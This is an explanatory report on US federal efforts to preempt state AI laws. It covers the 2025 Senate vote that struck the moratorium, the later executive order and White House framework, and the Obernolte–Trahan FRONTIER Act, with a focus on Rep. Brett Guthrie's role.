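Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, about a day after announcing it. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On the Senate floor she said Congress had failed to pass an online privacy law or her own bills on AI imitation, while the states had acted. All of this was already true on Sunday, so it does not explain why she changed her mind a day later. She more likely responded to pressure from the people she said the compromise had failed to protect, including governors, state legislators, attorneys general and members of the House.

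Many opponents of the moratorium were Republicans. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had signed a letter to Congress against it. The 40 attorneys general who had written in May came from both parties. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's home state, had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have cost the state its share of the $500 million, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican state representative behind that law, told the IAPP that Congress was "quite a ways away" from protecting his constituents.

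The White House's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported the moratorium. So did Microsoft and Meta, for which it was a top priority (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)). Business groups also campaigned for it, and the National Association of Manufacturers praised Cruz and Guthrie.

The moratorium also faced opposition in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill in May, said in early June that she had not known the clause was in it and would have voted no if she had. The House had passed the bill by one vote, and the Senate's version would have to return to the House, so her objection mattered more than one member's usually would, though party leaders might have persuaded her to support it. After the Senate vote she wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe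 for now" (The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025)).

### The vote of 1 July

The vote came early on Tuesday morning, near the end of an all-night session on amendments. Cruz called up the compromise and then withdrew it. He complained that "outside interests" had opposed the deal, naming China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, but not the Republican governors. He then said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted.

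Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Her amendment, number 2814, which she offered with Cantwell, read in full "Strike section 40012" and removed the $500 million along with the moratorium. According to the Congressional Record, 99 senators voted for it, including Cruz and Thune, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. Tillis did not speak on the amendment before the vote. He had already announced that he would oppose the whole bill (The Washington Times, 2025).

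Cruz did not explain his own vote, but he probably voted to remove the moratorium because there were no longer enough votes to keep it. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, so Blackburn's amendment needed only four Republican votes. She, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski put their names to the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had said he was willing to offer a similar one. With those four against the moratorium, the other Republicans could not save it, and voting to keep it would only have put them on record against their own governors and laws that protect children.

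Republican leaders also had little reason to prolong the fight. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had said they would vote against the bill, so the leaders could lose only one more Republican and still pass it. The bill passed later that morning by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

Cruz said the compromise "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, which is doubtful. Hawley, Collins and Murkowski would have needed only one more Republican to defeat it, and MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* names three others who had raised concerns: Rick Scott, John Cornyn and Ron Johnson. The five-year term and the list of exceptions might have satisfied all three, but the vote would probably have been close.

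The 99–1 tally is therefore a poor measure of opposition to preemption. Alvarez, who opposes preemption herself, attributes the moratorium's failure to its drafting and the awkward changes needed to satisfy the reconciliation rules, not to near-unanimous opposition among senators to a ban on state AI laws. She is mostly right, although MacDonough had twice allowed the moratorium and Republican dissent finally defeated it. The Byrd rule contributed indirectly by leading Cruz to attach the moratorium to broadband grants. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to that link, while others wanted to keep their states' AI laws.

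A better estimate of the opposition to this text is the 47 members of the Democratic caucus and about seven Republicans. Even that overstates the opposition to preemption in general, because Blackburn's objection to blocking state laws applied only "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. But outside reconciliation, supporters of preemption would need 60 votes, including at least seven from the Democratic caucus even if every Republican agreed.

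## What has become of federal preemption since, and what part has Guthrie played?

By early December 2026 Congress had still not preempted state AI laws. Guthrie kept asking for a preemption law, but other people led most of the attempts to pass one. After the Senate vote he said "We're still gonna work it" and hoped for "state preemption in the end", according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Radio Ink's *Guthrie Vows to Revive AI Law Freeze Despite Senate Rejection* reports that the result surprised him and that he had supported the five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn. He argued that a freeze on state rules would give Congress time to pass a federal standard within two years, though the moratorium he had put through the House was for ten. He did not make clear how or when he would try again.

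### The defence bill and the executive order

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the next attempt in November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that they wanted to add preemption to the defence bill. Members often try to attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

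It was never clear how much Scalise wanted to preempt. StateScoop described his proposal as a ban on enforcing state AI laws, while Bloomberg Government wrote of "some state laws" and named New York and California as the targets. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, that nobody had published the proposal's text, scope or length. On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he was still looking for other places to put it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

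Nine days later President Trump acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the broadband money not spent on building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both measures. The funding condition resembles Cruz's plan of the previous June, which Congress had declined to pass.

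Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) lists the order's exceptions as child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchases of AI, with other topics to be decided later. These exceptions limit what the White House could ask Congress to preempt, but they do not forbid the task force to sue over a child safety law.

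An executive order cannot do what the moratorium would have done, because it only instructs federal officials and does not override state law. If Congress had passed the moratorium, an employer sued under a state law on hiring software could have cited a federal statute that barred the suit. The order gives the employer no such defence. To block a state law, the Justice Department has to sue and argue that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and the state can normally keep enforcing the law until a judge stops it. The funding condition has a similar weakness, because an agency can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has allowed it.

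Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC made a similar argument about the Federal Trade Commission, which in July 2026 sought comment on a policy statement declaring that federal rules impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. An agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, so a policy statement is at most an argument that a court may accept or reject.

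Courts have not yet settled any of this. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced the Act before any court ruled. The new law, which Governor Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis already regretted parts of the original, so their effect is unclear. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a ruling on the task force's or the Commission's theory as something to wait for.

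### Guthrie and the White House framework

In February 2026 Jay Obernolte called the 2025 moratorium "a messaging amendment" that its supporters had never expected to get out of committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. Obernolte may have seen it that way, but his account fits poorly with what Guthrie's committee did. The committee rewrote the clause after talks with consumer groups, and seems to have paired it with federal spending to get it past the Byrd rule. This work would have been unnecessary if the clause had only been meant to send a message. Obernolte also said that preemption and federal regulation had to come "at the same time in the same piece of legislation", whereas in 2025 Guthrie had wanted to pause state AI laws first and write the federal standard afterwards.

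The executive order had told Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a national policy for Congress. The White House published the result, a four-page framework, on 20 March 2026. The framework, which did not itself change any law, recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws broadly and stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for what other people do with their products. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centres and their control over government purchases (Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*). The framework also recommended against any new federal AI regulator.

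Guthrie endorsed it the same day in a joint statement with Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and two other committee chairmen. They said that "Congress must take action" to beat China, and that House Republicans looked forward to "working across the aisle" on a national framework (House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026)). The statement does not mention state laws, probably out of tact, since preemption had already failed twice in that Congress.

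His committee had more influence on the part of the framework about children. According to Roll Call, that part roughly followed the approach House Republicans had taken at a recent Energy and Commerce markup, with more parental control over privacy, content and screen time. Guthrie had his own bill on children's online safety, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757). In August 2025 he and Frank Pallone had agreed to try for a bipartisan package, and their staff negotiated for more than 40 hours without reaching a deal. "The absence of bipartisan consensus cannot be an excuse for inaction", Guthrie told members before they took up a set of Republican bills (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*). He spoke about predators, addictive algorithms and parents, but not about AI chatbots or preempting state law.

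That failure was a bad sign for preemption. Blackburn had said in 2025 that Congress should protect children online before it blocked state laws, and a bill to block those laws would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Guthrie and Pallone both wanted a deal on children's safety and could not reach one, so they were unlikely to agree easily on AI as a whole.

### State laws on frontier models

While Congress negotiated, three states enacted laws of the kind the moratorium would have blocked. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require the largest developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits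 from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state.

The three laws differ in some details. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But a company could meet all three deadlines by following the shortest, so the patchwork is much less of a burden for frontier models so far than one would expect from Guthrie's figure of 1,000 bills.

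### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan had opposed the moratorium at the May 2025 hearing because it would have made Congress less likely to act. The draft largely met her objection, since it would have set federal rules and preempted state ones in the same law.

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but states could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists some of the affected laws. According to the document, the draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, on training data summaries, and part of a separate California law on watermarks.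 It would also have "federalized" the three states' frontier laws, though the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

This bar was much narrower than Guthrie's, which would have lasted ten years and covered AI systems and automated decisions as well as models. Under the draft, a state could still have required an employer to check its hiring software for discrimination, because the employer only uses the software. It is less clear whether a state could have required the software's developer to test it before release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) warns that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. A state could probably still have required a chatbot to tell users that it is not human, but a court might well have treated a requirement to train the chatbot differently as regulating development.

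In place of the state laws, the draft set federal duties modelled on them, which the 2025 moratorium had not done. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined by thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Licensed outside organisations would check every six months whether the developers' precautions were adequate, and breaches could cost up to $1 million a day.

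Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor set by the states into "a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer require more of developers than Congress did. He was right about some details. New York and Illinois allow less time for most incident reports than the draft did, and they can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million per violation. But the draft's audit requirements were stricter than theirs, because the outside organisations would have judged whether a company's safeguards were good enough, under a federal licensing system with no state equivalent.

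On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the Senate vote, Guthrie said people should not "count out" a federal framework that year and that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford (2026), in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). That proposal was almost certainly this draft. If so, he was ready to start from a bill that left states free to regulate most uses of AI, which his own moratorium would have stopped them from doing.

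### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption again before they introduced a bill. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to Guthrie's committee on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to court review.

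The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and rules on what states buy. State attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the federal duties. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI, a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases who had concerns about the June draft, praised the "narrower preemption".

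The word "new" could cause disputes in court. The summary says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but all three will predate the federal act if Congress passes it. Read literally, the clause would leave them in force and block only later laws. The sponsors may have meant "new" to cover any duty the federal act does not impose, in which case the clause would largely preempt the three laws. The drafters should have named those laws or said which reading they intended.

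Guthrie's role now depended mostly on whether he would schedule a vote, since a chairman largely controls what his committee marks up. By August no federal AI framework had left committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, pressed for a markup in September. He also wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in Guthrie's committee. In 2025 he had taken the moratorium from publication to a committee vote in three days, but that bill needed no Democratic support and faced a budget deadline.

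In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company promised to rewrite that part.

On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a revised summary that would make the federal standard a floor. The federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model for this approach, because that law sets national standards that states may exceed. Trahan has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

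It will sometimes be hard to tell which law protects people more. Suppose the federal act gives a developer 15 days to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million a day, while a state law requires a report within 72 hours but allows only one fine. The state law is stricter on timing but weaker on punishment. A court could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision, and comparing them provision by provision would save more of the state law.

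A floor would also leave out most of what Guthrie wanted from preemption, because companies would still face a patchwork of stricter laws in states that went further than Congress. The timing suggests that Trahan expected to need fewer Republican votes in the next House.

### Positions in December 2026

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that three speakers at a Washington conference on 1 December all wanted more oversight of AI and disagreed mainly about how much authority the states should give up. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Earlier in the year he withdrew a bill, which the White House had called unfixable, that would have required AI companies to publish safety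 plans. He intends to bring it back.

Fiefia also objected to a three-year preemption provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith attributes that provision to the "Frontier AI Act", but it matches the June draft, and Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date for preemption. Fiefia's objection applies even more strongly to Guthrie's ten-year moratorium.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked for one standard that companies could follow in all 50 states. He said preemption was not an objective "for its own sake". He gave a more concrete example of conflicting rules than Guthrie had in 2025. Some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages but restrict collecting or storing the personal information it would use to do so. This difficulty is real, but a single state's laws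 can create it, so a national AI standard would not necessarily remove it.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate therefore does not provide the data on what state laws cost companies that Gabe Evans had requested at the May 2025 hearing. According to the same analysis, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025.

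Butler's position was close to Trahan's revision. He wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. If a company then could not obey both a state law and the federal one, courts could apply the ordinary rule that the state law gives way.

### The end of Guthrie's chairmanship

Guthrie will lose the chairmanship when the new Congress meets in January 2027. By 10 November, Democrats had won at least 250 of 435 House seats and 54 Senate seats, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Committee seats usually follow each party's share of the House, so Republicans will also be a smaller minority on Energy and Commerce than Democrats are now. Democrats are preparing to take over the committee, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026).

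Frank Pallone will probably succeed him as chairman, because a committee's senior minority member normally takes over when control of the House changes. Democrats will formally settle their chairmanships in January. Pallone offered the committee amendment on the moratorium in May 2025. As chairman, he would decide whether the FRONTIER Act gets a markup once its sponsors reintroduce it, which they must do because bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress.

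Guthrie was still acting as chairman on 30 November, when he presented a bill on energy permits to the Rules Committee. He has until early January to deliver on his "don't count out" remark, but that is very unlikely because no AI framework has come out of his committee. As a senior Republican, he could still matter to a later deal, because Democrats will be short of 60 votes in the Senate and will need Trump's signature.
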